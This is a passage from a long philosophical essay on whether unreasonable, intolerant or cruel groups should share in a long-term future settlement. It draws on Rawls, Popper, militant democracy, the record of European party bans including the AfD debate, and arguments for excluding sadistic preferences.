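Reasonable citizens may form an insular group, but so might many other sets of people. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect known for its deadly 1993 standoff with federal authorities at Waco, Texas. If every Branch Davidian believed that only Branch Davidians should have a veto, their version of the rule would pass its own test as well as the liberal version does. So would a rule under which only people who believe in eternal punishment may judge principles of justice. Since each version denies a veto to everyone outside its own group,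 a society cannot adopt them all.

Estlund concludes that political liberals must claim that their version of political liberalism is true, as well as acceptable to reasonable people. Rawls had hoped to avoid such claims. He thought it was sectarian, and likely to divide people, to call a political conception true and to treat it as the only suitable basis of public reason just because it is true.

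Estlund argues that being a principle about justification does not exempt the rule from its own test. The moral reasons for applying the test to other doctrines apply here too, he says, and a liberal who imposed the rule on people with reasonable objections to it would be dogmatic. He answers Rawls's worry about sectarianism by saying that a person can call a principle true without specifying which religion or philosophy is true. He also needs truth only in a very thin sense, in which "murder is wrong" is true if and only if murder is wrong. He makes this one exception and otherwise keeps Rawls's approach, so no other doctrine has to be true to serve in political justification.

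Some defenders of Rawls think even this asks too much, because citizens can cooperate on shared terms without agreeing that the terms are true. They may be right about what citizens need to believe, but citizens still need a reason why their own test, rather than the Branch Davidians', entitles them to use force.

Calling the liberal test true won't persuade a Branch Davidian, who will say the same of his own test. Estlund accepts this and replies that at most one of them is right. His argument leaves the parties to an agreement about the future in much the same position as Forst, who had to assume a level of justification above the parties' conflict. They can exclude the retributivists' version of the test, but they have to defend the moral claim that people owe one another reasons for the power they exercise, so they can't present the line they draw as neutral.

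### A different line between societies

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls set a different limit on toleration when he asked how a liberal society should treat other societies. He argued that liberal peoples should tolerate some peoples who are not liberal, by which he meant accepting them as equal members of an international society as well as leaving them alone.

He calls these peoples "decent". A decent people has no aggressive aims and respects basic human rights, which include rights to subsistence and security, freedom from slavery, some freedom of conscience, personal property and equal treatment of like cases. Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common good, and its government consults the various groups in society and answers their objections. His invented example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths may practise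 their religion without fear. Rawls would count a party that tried to introduce this rule in a liberal democracy as unreasonable, but he accepts the Kazanistanis, as a separate people, as members in good standing of the Society of Peoples.

This toleration does not extend to outlaw states, which wage aggressive war or violate human rights. Other peoples may condemn them, impose sanctions and, in grave cases, intervene by force.

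Critics, among them the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, object that Rawls is inconsistent. A dissenter in Kazanistan may want equal political rights as much as a dissenter in a liberal country, yet Rawls asks liberal peoples to respect a society that denies her those rights. Rawls argues that decent peoples deserve respect as peoples and are more likely to reform if outsiders do not treat them with contempt. He also insists that such a society must let dissenters emigrate and help them do so.

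Communities in distant galaxies look more like peoples than like fellow citizens, because they would share few institutions and none would have to live under another's laws. That favours the more permissive standard for resources that a community uses by itself. But a community that votes on rules binding everyone has power over the others, so Rawls's stricter domestic test is appropriate for that vote. A group like the Kazanistanis could then receive a galaxy but not an equal vote on a shared constitution.

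But the comparison is too generous to distant communities in some respects. Kazanistan already exists, whereas the parties would be helping to found a new society by giving its rulers an unclaimed galaxy. Emigration might be impossible, especially for people the rulers had created and never told about other societies. The reform Rawls hoped for is also less assured over very long periods. Schmidt and Barrett note that institutions tend to reproduce themselves, and report economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI surveillance and life extension could let dictators hold power for a very long time. Parties who adopted the permissive line would therefore need to guarantee dissenters a way out before anyone settled.

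### The four groups again

Rawls's test depends on what people are prepared to do to others, so it does not exclude every sadist. A man with sadistic wishes who always puts fair terms first is a reasonable citizen with a full say. A sadist who demands the freedom to torture other people fails the test, and a community that tortures its own members is an outlaw state even if it respects its neighbours' borders. This closes part of the gap in Forst's account, because a sadist's human victims have rights even if they were never parties to the agreement. But Rawls's test does not protect victims who are not persons in his sense. He bases equal justice on the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, and a sadist might create minds that could suffer terribly but had neither capacity.

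Dominators fail the domestic test because they deny that others are free and equal. Under the international test, the result depends largely on how they rule. A dominator who keeps slaves violates human rights even if the slaves are content. One who rules through a hierarchy, consults his subjects, protects their basic rights and attacks nobody might qualify as the leader of a decent people. Of the four groups, dominators gain the most when the international test replaces the domestic one.

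Many retributivists are reasonable in Rawls's sense. He does not object to believers who think that God will punish the wicked after death, or that there is no salvation outside their church, as long as they do not use the state to enforce these beliefs. A retributivist who wants to build a hell and fill it with convicted sinners is unreasonable, because the sinners remain citizens and could not reasonably be expected to accept endless torment because of someone else's theology. A distant society that built one would violate any plausible reading of Rawls's list of human rights.

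The indifferent may pass both tests while causing enormous suffering. Someone who buys meat from factory farms can offer every fellow citizen fair terms and abide by them. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he spoke of duties of compassion towards them, but he placed those duties outside his theory of justice. In *Political Liberalism*, he again left open what people owe to animals, and said such questions were not usually constitutional essentials. Citizens may therefore vote to protect animals for religious or philosophical reasons. Quong's extension of public reason to all political decisions seems to make this harder, since supporters of such protections would need reasons that indifferent but reasonable citizens could accept.

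That exemption does not cover an indifferent person who neglects other human beings, or artificial minds with the same two moral capacities. The result depends heavily on which beings count as persons, and Rawls's theory offers little protection to a creature whose only relevant capacity is the capacity to suffer. Parties who adopted his test would need a separate rule about suffering to protect such creatures everywhere.

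### Overlapping consensus and the values of AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought Rawls into the debate about which values AI systems should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to identify the one true morality. He considers an overlapping consensus on human rights, which people from different cultures may support for different reasons. He also discusses letting people choose principles without knowing their own position in society, and combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

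Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that an AI system should do more than follow its user's intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard justifies the system's conduct to everyone it affects. They propose principles that come from a fair process and that people with different beliefs can accept as justified. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude AI models in 2026 has a related aim, that Claude should act in ways a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept. Designers who adopt such a standard face Friedman's problem of deciding whose objections are reasonable.

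## The paradox of tolerance and restraint in self-defence

Rawls would deny unreasonable people a say in the terms of justice. A more permissive position gives every party a full share, whatever it values, and restrains only those who threaten to overturn the arrangement. The parties then wouldn't have to agree on which values are abhorrent, because they would judge each party by what it is about to do to the others.

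### What Popper wrote

The philosopher Karl Popper set out his paradox of tolerance in a note to the seventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). As Mounk points out in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, Popper barely returned to it. Popper starts with an older puzzle about freedom. If nobody restrains anybody, the bully is free to enslave the meek, and most people end up with very little freedom. Similarly, people bent on destroying a tolerant society will succeed if that society refuses to defend itself.

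Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* describes a widely shared social media cartoon of Popper explaining the paradox. Popper's own position is narrower than the popular lesson that a tolerant society must never tolerate the intolerant. He says at once that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be unwise while argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claims only a right to suppress them if necessary, even by force, because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to argument, and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

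Popper is harsher at the end of the note, where he says that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder or to reviving the slave trade. Mounk denies that Popper advocated censorship. That seems right about intolerant opinions, but Popper would clearly have punished some speech. His comparison with murder suggests that he meant people who urge others to persecute someone, though "preaching intolerance" could cover much more.

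### Rawls on the intolerant sect

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls first considers whether an intolerant religious sect could complain if others refused to tolerate it. He thinks it could not, because a person can complain only about violations of principles he accepts himself. The sect's members may reply that their own principle, that all must obey God and accept the truth, applies to everyone, themselves included. Rawls answers with the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own religion or place in society. Nobody in that position would let a single authority settle everyone's religious duties, so each would insist on an equal right to decide for himself.

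Tolerant citizens still may not suppress the sect merely because it has no right to complain. Denying anyone equal liberty without sufficient reason is unjust, and other people may object to it even if the sect cannot. Rawls accepts self-protection as a sufficient reason, so citizens may restrict the sect's freedom when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. They may always force the sect to respect other people's liberty, but they may not restrict the sect's own liberty while the constitution is secure. They also may not take liberty from some people simply to give others more.

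The words "with reason" require a party that wants to restrain another to offer evidence that people outside its own faith can check. Rousseau thought that people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned, so he refused to tolerate religions that taught there was no salvation outside the church. Aquinas defended executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money. Rawls rejects both arguments but thinks Aquinas's is worse. Rousseau made a prediction about public order that experience could disprove, and Rawls thinks it did. Experience could not refute Aquinas, because his premises were matters of faith.

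Rawls also expects free institutions to moderate the sect, because people tend to become loyal to a just constitution that protects their liberties and benefits them. This takes time, so it may fail if the sect is already strong enough to impose its will or grows too quickly. In that case, Rawls says, citizens face a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

His hope may be too optimistic about fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people who treat doubt as evil and compromise as betrayal. Such people might enjoy a constitution's protection for generations without becoming loyal to it. A community that lives alone in a distant galaxy also gets fewer of the benefits that are supposed to make it loyal.

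### Loewenstein's militant democracy

*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Karl Loewenstein, 1937) addressed the emergency that Rawls would later leave to practical judgement. Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, wrote when dictators already ruled much of Europe. He described how fascist parties claimed the freedoms of speech and assembly, won seats in parliament, made parliament unworkable, and built private armies under the pretence of protecting their meetings. The Weimar Republic did little to stop them. Its ban on political uniforms, introduced in spring 1932, lasted less than two months.

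He concluded that "Democracy must become militant." Following him, later writers use "militant democracy" to mean a democracy that legally restricts parties or people who use its freedoms to abolish it.

Loewenstein considers the objection that laws cannot kill an idea. For example, Germany outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats recovered as soon as the law lapsed. He replies that fascism has no real ideas and is only a technique for gaining and holding power, and that a government that understands the technique can defeat it.

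This reply would let democrats restrain fascists for their methods alone, but the claim that fascists had no real ideas is doubtful. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents Nazism as a set of values that its believers held with complete certainty. If that is correct, the objection about ideas applies to fascism too. Some of Loewenstein's remedies would work anyway, since a party without a private army is less dangerous even if its members' beliefs have not changed.

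In his second article, Loewenstein lists the defences that European democracies had adopted or were considering. They included laws against party militias, uniforms and weapons; bans on subversive parties and the removal of their deputies; limits on speech that disparaged democratic institutions; and a political police. Many of the party bans made members guilty even if nobody could prove that they knew of the party's aims. Loewenstein admits that the border between slander and fair criticism is "exceedingly dim". He accepts these drawbacks because he thinks democracies are in effect at war, and he would defend democracy even by violating its fundamental principles. By the end he recommends a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy.

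Loewenstein's survey shows how governments could misuse such powers. In December 1936 the Swiss government proposed a public order bill that outlawed the Communist Party by name. Loewenstein thought communism had less chance in Switzerland than in perhaps any other European democracy, and he suspected the government itself of fascist sympathies. His own judgement was not reliable either. Nitzschner notes in *Democratising militant democracy?* that he later praised the militancy of autocratic regimes in Latin America. According to the historian Udi Greenberg, as summarised by e-flux Conversations in *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*, militant democracy influenced the American government during the Second World War, when it held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in preventive detention.

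### Kirshner and Rijpkema's limits

Alexander Kirshner (2014), in *A Theory of Militant Democracy*, tries to justify restraint without giving up democratic principles. He starts from the view that anti-democrats have as much right as anyone else to take part in politics. In his account, the state may intervene when they interfere with other people's participation, for example by violently driving voters from the polls. Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013) reports two of his examples, the Nazi Party and the American Democratic Party between the Civil War and the 1960s. Kirshner approves of the decision not to disenfranchise the Dixiecrats, the Southern Democrats who opposed their party's civil rights programme in the late 1940s.

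Kirshner's model of good policy is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which he discusses in a chapter of *Militant Democracy and Its Critics* (Malkopoulou and Kirshner, 2019). The law gave the federal government control over changes to state electoral rules, so that states could not keep African Americans from voting. People who wanted to disenfranchise their neighbours lost the power to do so but kept their own votes. Kirshner would still exclude a group whose participation endangered other people's rights or representative government, but only after the state had made every effort to include it.

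In his dissertation *Weerbare democratie* (2015), the Dutch legal scholar Bastiaan Rijpkema develops an argument that the constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh made in 1936. He argues that a democracy may prevent voters from abolishing it, to protect its power to correct its own mistakes. Voters can undo almost any other decision once they see its results, but if they abolish democracy, they lose the means of peacefully changing their minds.

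Rijpkema says self-correction needs regular free elections, competition between parties and free speech. A party becomes a legitimate target only when it threatens one of these. He also considers letting parties compete only if they endorse principles such as freedom of religion and equality before the law, but prefers the narrower rule because governments would find it harder to abuse. Under his rule, a racist party that accepted elections, opposition and criticism could compete, though it would fail Rawls's test of reasonableness.

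He adds procedural safeguards. An independent court should decide, with a right of appeal. A body at some distance from government and parliament should make the request, and an international court should be able to review the result.

### Defending democracy by undemocratic means

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, held that a majority acts illegitimately if it excludes part of the voting population. The political theorists Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman agree, and accuse militant democrats of distrusting people's capacity to govern themselves. Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser warns of "democratic self-injury", the damage a democracy does to its own freedoms and legitimacy when it represses its enemies. Doomen (2016), in *Mitigated Democracy*, argues that militant democracy does not defend the democratic procedure itself, because anyone who stops a majority from ending elections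 by a proper vote is protecting something other than that procedure.

Rijpkema can admit this. He wants to protect every later vote, including the votes of people who will come to regret the decision. Kirshner adds that inaction may do more harm, because a minority loses its equal place in politics if the state lets others take it away. These replies seem to me...

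## What the record of party bans shows

Most European democracies have at some time banned a political party, a power Loewenstein wanted them to have. On the legal website Verfassungsblog, the political scientist Angela Bourne describes a study she carried out with Fernando Casal Bértoa, which found that 20 of 37 European democracies banned parties between 1945 and 2015, more than 50 parties in all. These cases offer some evidence on whether excluding its enemies makes a democracy safer, and whether governments use the power only against parties that threaten it.

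The count is not reassuring on the second point. Turkey imposed 16 of the 52 bans that the two researchers counted. Half of the banned parties could win at most one or two per cent of the vote. Parties of national minorities, such as Kurds and Basques, made up the largest group, with 21 bans excluding France, whose total nobody could verify. Governments usually accused these parties of extremism or links to armed groups, and were sometimes right. But the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that several of the bans, including some on Kurdish parties and one on a Macedonian party in Bulgaria, had violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

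### How Germany's test changed

Under the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one.

The court first did so in 1952, against the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi party that had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. The judges defined the basic order as one that rules out government by force or arbitrary will, and listed its elements, including human rights, independent courts and the right to form an opposition. They found that the party resembled the Nazi Party in its aims, leaders and top-down organisation. They ruled within a year of the government's application.

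The case against the Communist Party took almost five years. The party's share of the vote had fallen from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953, and by the time the court banned it in 1956, it was no danger. The judges held that a party could not be banned just for believing in Marxism-Leninism and had to be actively fighting the constitutional order. But they also held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

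The court gave up that last rule when it considered the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. A first attempt to ban the NPD, begun in 2001, had collapsed. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that it failed mainly because the domestic intelligence service had informants high up in the party, so nobody could be sure how far the state had shaped the evidence. The second attempt ended with the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, which sets out the present test in detail.

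The judges reduced the protected order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign for a monarchy, or for replacing parliament with referendums, without risking a ban, but it may not aim to give some people a lower legal status because of their race or origin. To be banned, a party must also work systematically towards its hostile aims. It need not break the law or pose a concrete danger, but there must be weighty evidence that it could possibly succeed, a requirement the court called "potentiality". To assess this, judges look at the party's membership, money, election results, allies and public offices. Violence counts as strong evidence by itself, and so does creating a climate of fear that keeps people out of politics, even in a single region.

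The NPD met every part of this test except the last. It wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working to create one. But according to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and no other party was willing to govern with it. The judges unanimously refused to ban it.

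The 1956 test would exclude a weak but hostile group just for its aims and efforts, while under the 2017 test the other parties would have to leave it alone until it could possibly win. The 2017 test is close to the position that people should restrain others only in self-defence, although the German test is stricter about aims than Rijpkema's, because the court treats racial discrimination as an attack on the basic order itself.

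Bourne and Casal Bértoa (2017) concluded in *Germany no longer bans extremist parties* that the ruling had made the party ban unusable in practice. Parliament soon created a milder measure, a 2017 constitutional amendment that allows the court to cut off a hostile party's state funding. The court first did so in January 2024, when it excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. It explained in *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) that the party's chance of success is irrelevant to this measure. The party lost no money at the time because it had won only 0.1% of the vote in 2021 and already did not qualify for funding.

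### The dispute over the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) has too much support to escape a ban on the grounds that it is weak. In September 2026 it won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and 38.2% in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, and a national poll put it at 29.5%, ten points ahead of the Christian Democrats. These figures come from *German SPD Calls for Review of Potential AfD Ban Amid Polling Gains*, an article in the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News that relied on agency reports. The legal dispute is now about the party's aims. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist, and the AfD sued. According to finanzen.at's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026), a court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for interim relief in February 2026 and is due to begin the main hearing on 10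 March 2027.

More than 1,000 jurists signed an open letter accusing the AfD of violating human dignity and democracy and urging politicians to apply for a ban at once, as n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported in August. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reported in June that experts who had studied the party's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements rated an application's chances as good. Boris Pistorius of the Social Democrats and Cem Özdemir of the Greens proposed a narrower case against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, concentrating on four eastern state branches, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reported that they did not expect the court to ban the whole party.

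Most leading Christian Democrats are sceptical of a ban. Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the legal hurdle very high. The Bavarian premier Markus Söder warns of making the party a martyr, and Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, points out that a case could take years and still fail. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski adds that the concerns that draw voters to the AfD, such as migration and the economy, would remain after a ban. In a May 2026 poll that Correctiv cites, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one. In early December the federal and state interior ministers met in Hamburg but reached no joint decision on the party, according to news.de's *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reports that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, told an interviewer she expected her opponents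 to attempt a ban in 2027.

The AfD shows how awkward the 2017 test can be in practice. The court may not ban a party that has no chance of success, but by the time a party does have a chance, it may have millions of voters and a claim to govern. The judges saw this danger and said that the state need not wait until success is probable, since the provision is meant to prevent another Weimar. In principle, there is a period in which a party is strong enough to ban and still weak enough for a ban to be manageable. Politicians have to notice that period before it ends, and the party's supporters will suspect their motives because the politicians who must apply for the ban are its rivals.

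While they argued about a ban, the interior ministers took a more modest precaution. Their conference used to require unanimity, so an AfD minister from Saxony-Anhalt could have blocked any decision. The ministers changed the rule so that 13 of the 16 states can decide for all. An AfD minister would still have a seat and a vote, but no veto. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said he had in mind a possible left-wing minister from Berlin as well as the AfD. A rule that politicians adopt against one feared opponent can easily be used against others, though losing a veto does much less damage than losing a vote.

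### What happened after the bans

Weimar Germany banned the Nazi Party nationwide after Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in November 1923. Its members stood for parliament on a joint list with another far-right group and won 6.5% of the vote in May 1924, then 3% in December. Hitler served less than a year of a five-year sentence. In February 1925, after he promised to respect the law, the Bavarian government let him found the party again.

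The far-right vote had already halved by the end of 1924, as the economy recovered, and in 1928 the legal Nazi Party won only 2.6%. Its large gains came after the Depression began, with 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932. People who favour bans can still argue that this one worked and that Bavaria lifted it far too soon. A longer ban might have left Hitler without an organisation when the crisis came, or another party might have taken his place. The case does show that a promise of good behaviour from the leader of an armed revolt was poor evidence of how he would behave, and that the authorities failed to act again when the danger became much greater.

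In January 1998, Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that was already powerful. Under Necmettin Erbakan, it had won more than a fifth of the vote in 1995, become the largest party in parliament and led a coalition government for about a year. The court ruled that the party had acted against the secular principles of the constitution, and barred Erbakan and several colleagues from party politics for five years.

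The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban on Turkey's Welfare Party in February 2003. The judges objected to statements by Welfare politicians in favour of Islamic law and of separate legal systems for different religious communities, and noted that some members had not ruled out force. They also thought the party had a real chance of governing alone and carrying out its plans. The German court summarises this case law as allowing a state to act before a party has seized power if the danger is "sufficiently established and imminent", provided that the ban meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the threat.

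By the time Strasbourg ruled, a party founded by former Welfare members had won power in Turkey. Welfare's members had first moved to a new party, Virtue, which the Constitutional Court banned in 2001. Some of them, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Welfare mayor of Istanbul, then founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP). In November 2002, three months before the judgment, the AKP won 34% of the vote and almost two thirds of the seats. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP too, one short of the number required, and the court cut the party's state funding instead.

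The AKP's founders had dropped much of Erbakan's programme and at first pursued democratic reforms and membership of the European Union, so one can argue that the bans succeeded. But Erdoğan later jailed opponents and journalists and concentrated power in the presidency. The courts had prepared for a party that would introduce religious law, while the serious damage to Turkish democracy came from a leader who took control of its institutions. The bans may have changed the movement's demands, but they did not keep its leaders out of power, and the judges did not predict well how those leaders would use it.

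In April 2004 an appeal court in Ghent, Belgium, convicted three associations of helping a group that incited racial discrimination. The associations supported Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party hostile to immigrants. The conviction did not formally ban the party but could have stripped it of its state funding and access to the media. Two months later the party won 24% of the vote in the Flemish election. When Belgium's highest court upheld the conviction in November, the party dissolved itself and returned within days as Vlaams Belang, with much the same leaders and a somewhat milder programme.

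Vlaams Belang fell to about 6% of the vote in the Flemish election of 2014 and recovered to almost 23% in 2024. The conviction explains neither change well. The party lost most of its voters to a more moderate nationalist party, the New Flemish Alliance, and later won many of them back. The case did make the party more careful in its public statements, which may be all that a law against incitement can achieve.

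Spain's experience with the Basque party Batasuna is more encouraging. The Spanish courts banned it in 2003 as part of the armed group ETA and also excluded several successors. ETA gave up its armed campaign in 2011. The following year the Constitutional Court allowed Sortu, a new party that had rejected ETA's violence, to register. The ban gave Basque separatists a clear condition for returning to politics, which they could meet without giving up their goal of independence. But police pressure and the loss of public sympathy had also weakened ETA, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed to ending its campaign.

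### Why the results are hard to read

Bourne and Casal Bértoa recorded which parties governments banned and on what grounds, but they did not estimate how the bans affected votes or violence. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare banned parties with similar parties that remained legal, which is difficult because governments do not choose their targets at random.

Bans often target weak parties, so a small party that disappears after a ban might have disappeared anyway. West Germany's Communists had lost more than half their vote share before the court banned them. The NPD is a useful comparison because it was never banned. It won up to 9.8% in state elections in the 1960s and 4.3% in the federal election of 1969, then won no seats in any state or federal parliament for 35 years. It revived briefly in two eastern states after 2004, then sank to 0.1%. If the court had banned the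 NPD in 1969, people would probably now cite its decline as proof that bans work.

Governments also ban former ruling parties just after a regime has collapsed, as Italy did with the Fascists and Latvia and Lithuania did with the Communists. These parties had been very powerful, but they had already lost control of the state before they were banned. Their failure to return is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could remove a strong party from a functioning democracy.

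Fourteen bans in the count concerned parties large enough to affect national or regional politics, which makes them the most relevant to a party like the AfD. In most of those cases, voters soon found a substitute. After Greece outlawed its Communist Party, the party that replaced it won an average of 14% of the vote in six elections. The Basque, Kurdish, Turkish Islamist and Flemish parties also had successors. The Socialist Reich Party had no successor on the same scale, but it was only three years old and was competing with a government that presided over an economic boom. The evidence suggests that a ban can disrupt an organisation and sometimes moderate its successor, but there is little sign that it can eliminate widely held views.

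### What carries over to a settlement of the future

People who negotiate a lasting agreement could borrow some of the German court's safeguards. They could require evidence of what a group is doing as well as what it believes, keep the judges independent of those who ask for an exclusion, and reject evidence that the group's opponents helped to create. They could also use smaller measures first. Germany dealt separately with three things that this report counts as a share of the future. The court withdrew a party's public money and the ministers prepared to take away a veto, but in both cases the party's supporters kept their votes.

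A test based on threat would still miss the sadist who stays in his own galaxy, since he endangers only the beings he creates there. In a democracy, ordinary criminal law protects people from a party too weak to ban, and the court expressly relied on it to deal with the NPD's threats and intimidation. A distant galaxy would need some equivalent, with a broader definition of who counts as a victim, because the German court bases dignity on membership of the human race, which would exclude animals and digital minds.

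The larger difference is that a party ban removes an organisation but lets its supporters keep their votes. A Welfare Party supporter lost his party in 1998, but he could vote for Virtue in the next election. If a settlement denied his group any share, he would lose both his vote and the resources themselves. The record of party bans is therefore a poor guide to whether permanent exclusion would work. Bans often failed to keep a movement out of politics because its supporters could vote for somebody else. Excluding the supporters too might well be more effective, but that would also make it far more harmful to exclude the wrong people.

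Governments and courts have also been able to change their minds about party bans. Bavaria readmitted the Nazis, which was a disaster. Spain let Basque separatists return once they had rejected violence, and West Germany allowed communists to found a new party in 1968, with no harm to its democracy. In 2017, German judges decided that the test their predecessors had used in 1956 was too loose. They could correct it for the next party because there were still elections to contest and a court to hear the case, but a group that had permanently lost its share of the long-term future would gain nothing from a better test sixty years later.

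## The case for refusing any share to cruelty

Some people hold that the wish to make others suffer should get no share of the future, even if the person who has it is peaceful and would offer a lot in return. This view is stricter than restraining others only in self-defence, which would mean leaving alone a sadist who keeps to his own galaxy, because he threatens nobody who signed the agreement. Some defenders of the stricter view are utilitarians who otherwise count everyone's preferences. Others start from the ethics of compromise, or from the responsibility people bear for wrongs they help others to commit.

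### Leaving malice out of the sum

Preference utilitarians judge a policy by adding up everyone's gains and losses, and they count getting what one prefers as a gain. Suppose 1,001 sadists want to watch the torture of one victim. If each sadist would gain 1 unit and the victim would lose 1,000, the total is +1, so on this view the torture should go ahead. However much the victim suffers, enough sadists would outweigh it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks pure preference utilitarianism fails, particularly in cases involving sadists.

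In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi keeps the theory but changes which preferences it counts. He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation, and Harsanyi accepts that some malice may survive it. He therefore also excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In the example, this removes the sadists' 1,001 units, so the total is −1,000 however many sadists there are.

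His reason is that utilitarians' obligations to other people come from a general goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him, but not to help him hurt someone else out of spite. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". His wishes for food, music and company count as much as anyone's, and only his wish to hurt people is excluded. Applied to the future, this would give a sadist the share that his other wishes justify. A person who wanted only other people's pain would get nothing beyond his basic rights.

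Harsanyi mentions that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed. Smart imagined two universes, each with a single inhabitant who falsely believes that other beings are in torment. One inhabitant is delighted by this belief, and the other grieves. Smart preferred the universe with the delighted inhabitant, because the deluded sadist is happy and can't harm anyone. Harsanyi's reason doesn't count against Smart's preference, since nobody would be helping the sadist to hurt anyone. That reason supports ignoring a wish for real victims, but it is compatible with a settlement that lets sadists enjoy as much fiction as they like, provided that nothing in the fiction can feel.

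### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, about what I get, and external preferences, about what other people get. He imagined healthy racists who want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. If officials count what the racists want, the black patient's chances depend on how much his neighbours respect him as well as on how ill he is, and the officials no longer treat him as an equal.

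Dworkin's argument excludes benevolent external preferences as well as hostile ones. He later imagined a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Officials who counted those wishes would in effect give Sarah a double vote, which no fair constitution would do.

Dworkin's rule of ignoring external preferences could harm the victims whom an exclusion is supposed to protect. Suppose the sadists want to torture an animal, and the parties count only human preferences. The animal's only protection is that some humans care about it, and their concern is an external preference. If the parties ignore that concern along with the sadists' malice, nothing counts in the animal's favor. Anyone who adopts Dworkin's rule for the future would therefore need to count the victims directly. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion removes the sadists' malice but still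 counts other people's concern for the animal.

It is also unclear whether a sadist's preference is external. He wants excitement for himself, but that excitement depends on someone else's pain. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are often too entangled for officials to separate, which is partly why he thought people need rights against the majority. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore altruistic and malicious concern for other people's welfare, but only where that concern goes beyond its effect on one's own welfare. Under that rule, the preference of a retributivist who takes no pleasure in punishment would not count, while a sadist's enjoyment apparently still would. Harsanyi avoids this odd result by considering what the sadist enjoys.

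The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended this kind of exclusion in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He favoured removing nasty preferences before officials add anything up, rather than counting them and relying on rights to block the worst results. He pointed out that people have more than one set of preferences. A man may have spiteful wishes that he would be ashamed to defend in public and would rather not have. Officials who ignore his spite may be respecting preferences he cares about more.

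That defence does not cover a sadist who is proud of his cruelty, so the reason for excluding his wish must be the harm to his victims. But Goodin's distinction does matter when the parties divide resources. If they merely forbid the torture, the 1,001 sadists can still say that they have lost 1,001 units of satisfaction and ask for compensation, perhaps an extra galaxy to use for something else. If the parties also give the wish for torture no weight, they owe the sadists no compensation for it.

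### Compromises that nobody should sign

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit reaches a similar conclusion without adding up preferences. He admires political compromise and thinks people may give up a good deal of justice for peace. But in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) makes an exception for what he calls a rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. He singles out these two evils because he thinks morality depends on recognising a shared humanity, so a regime that denies it attacks morality itself.

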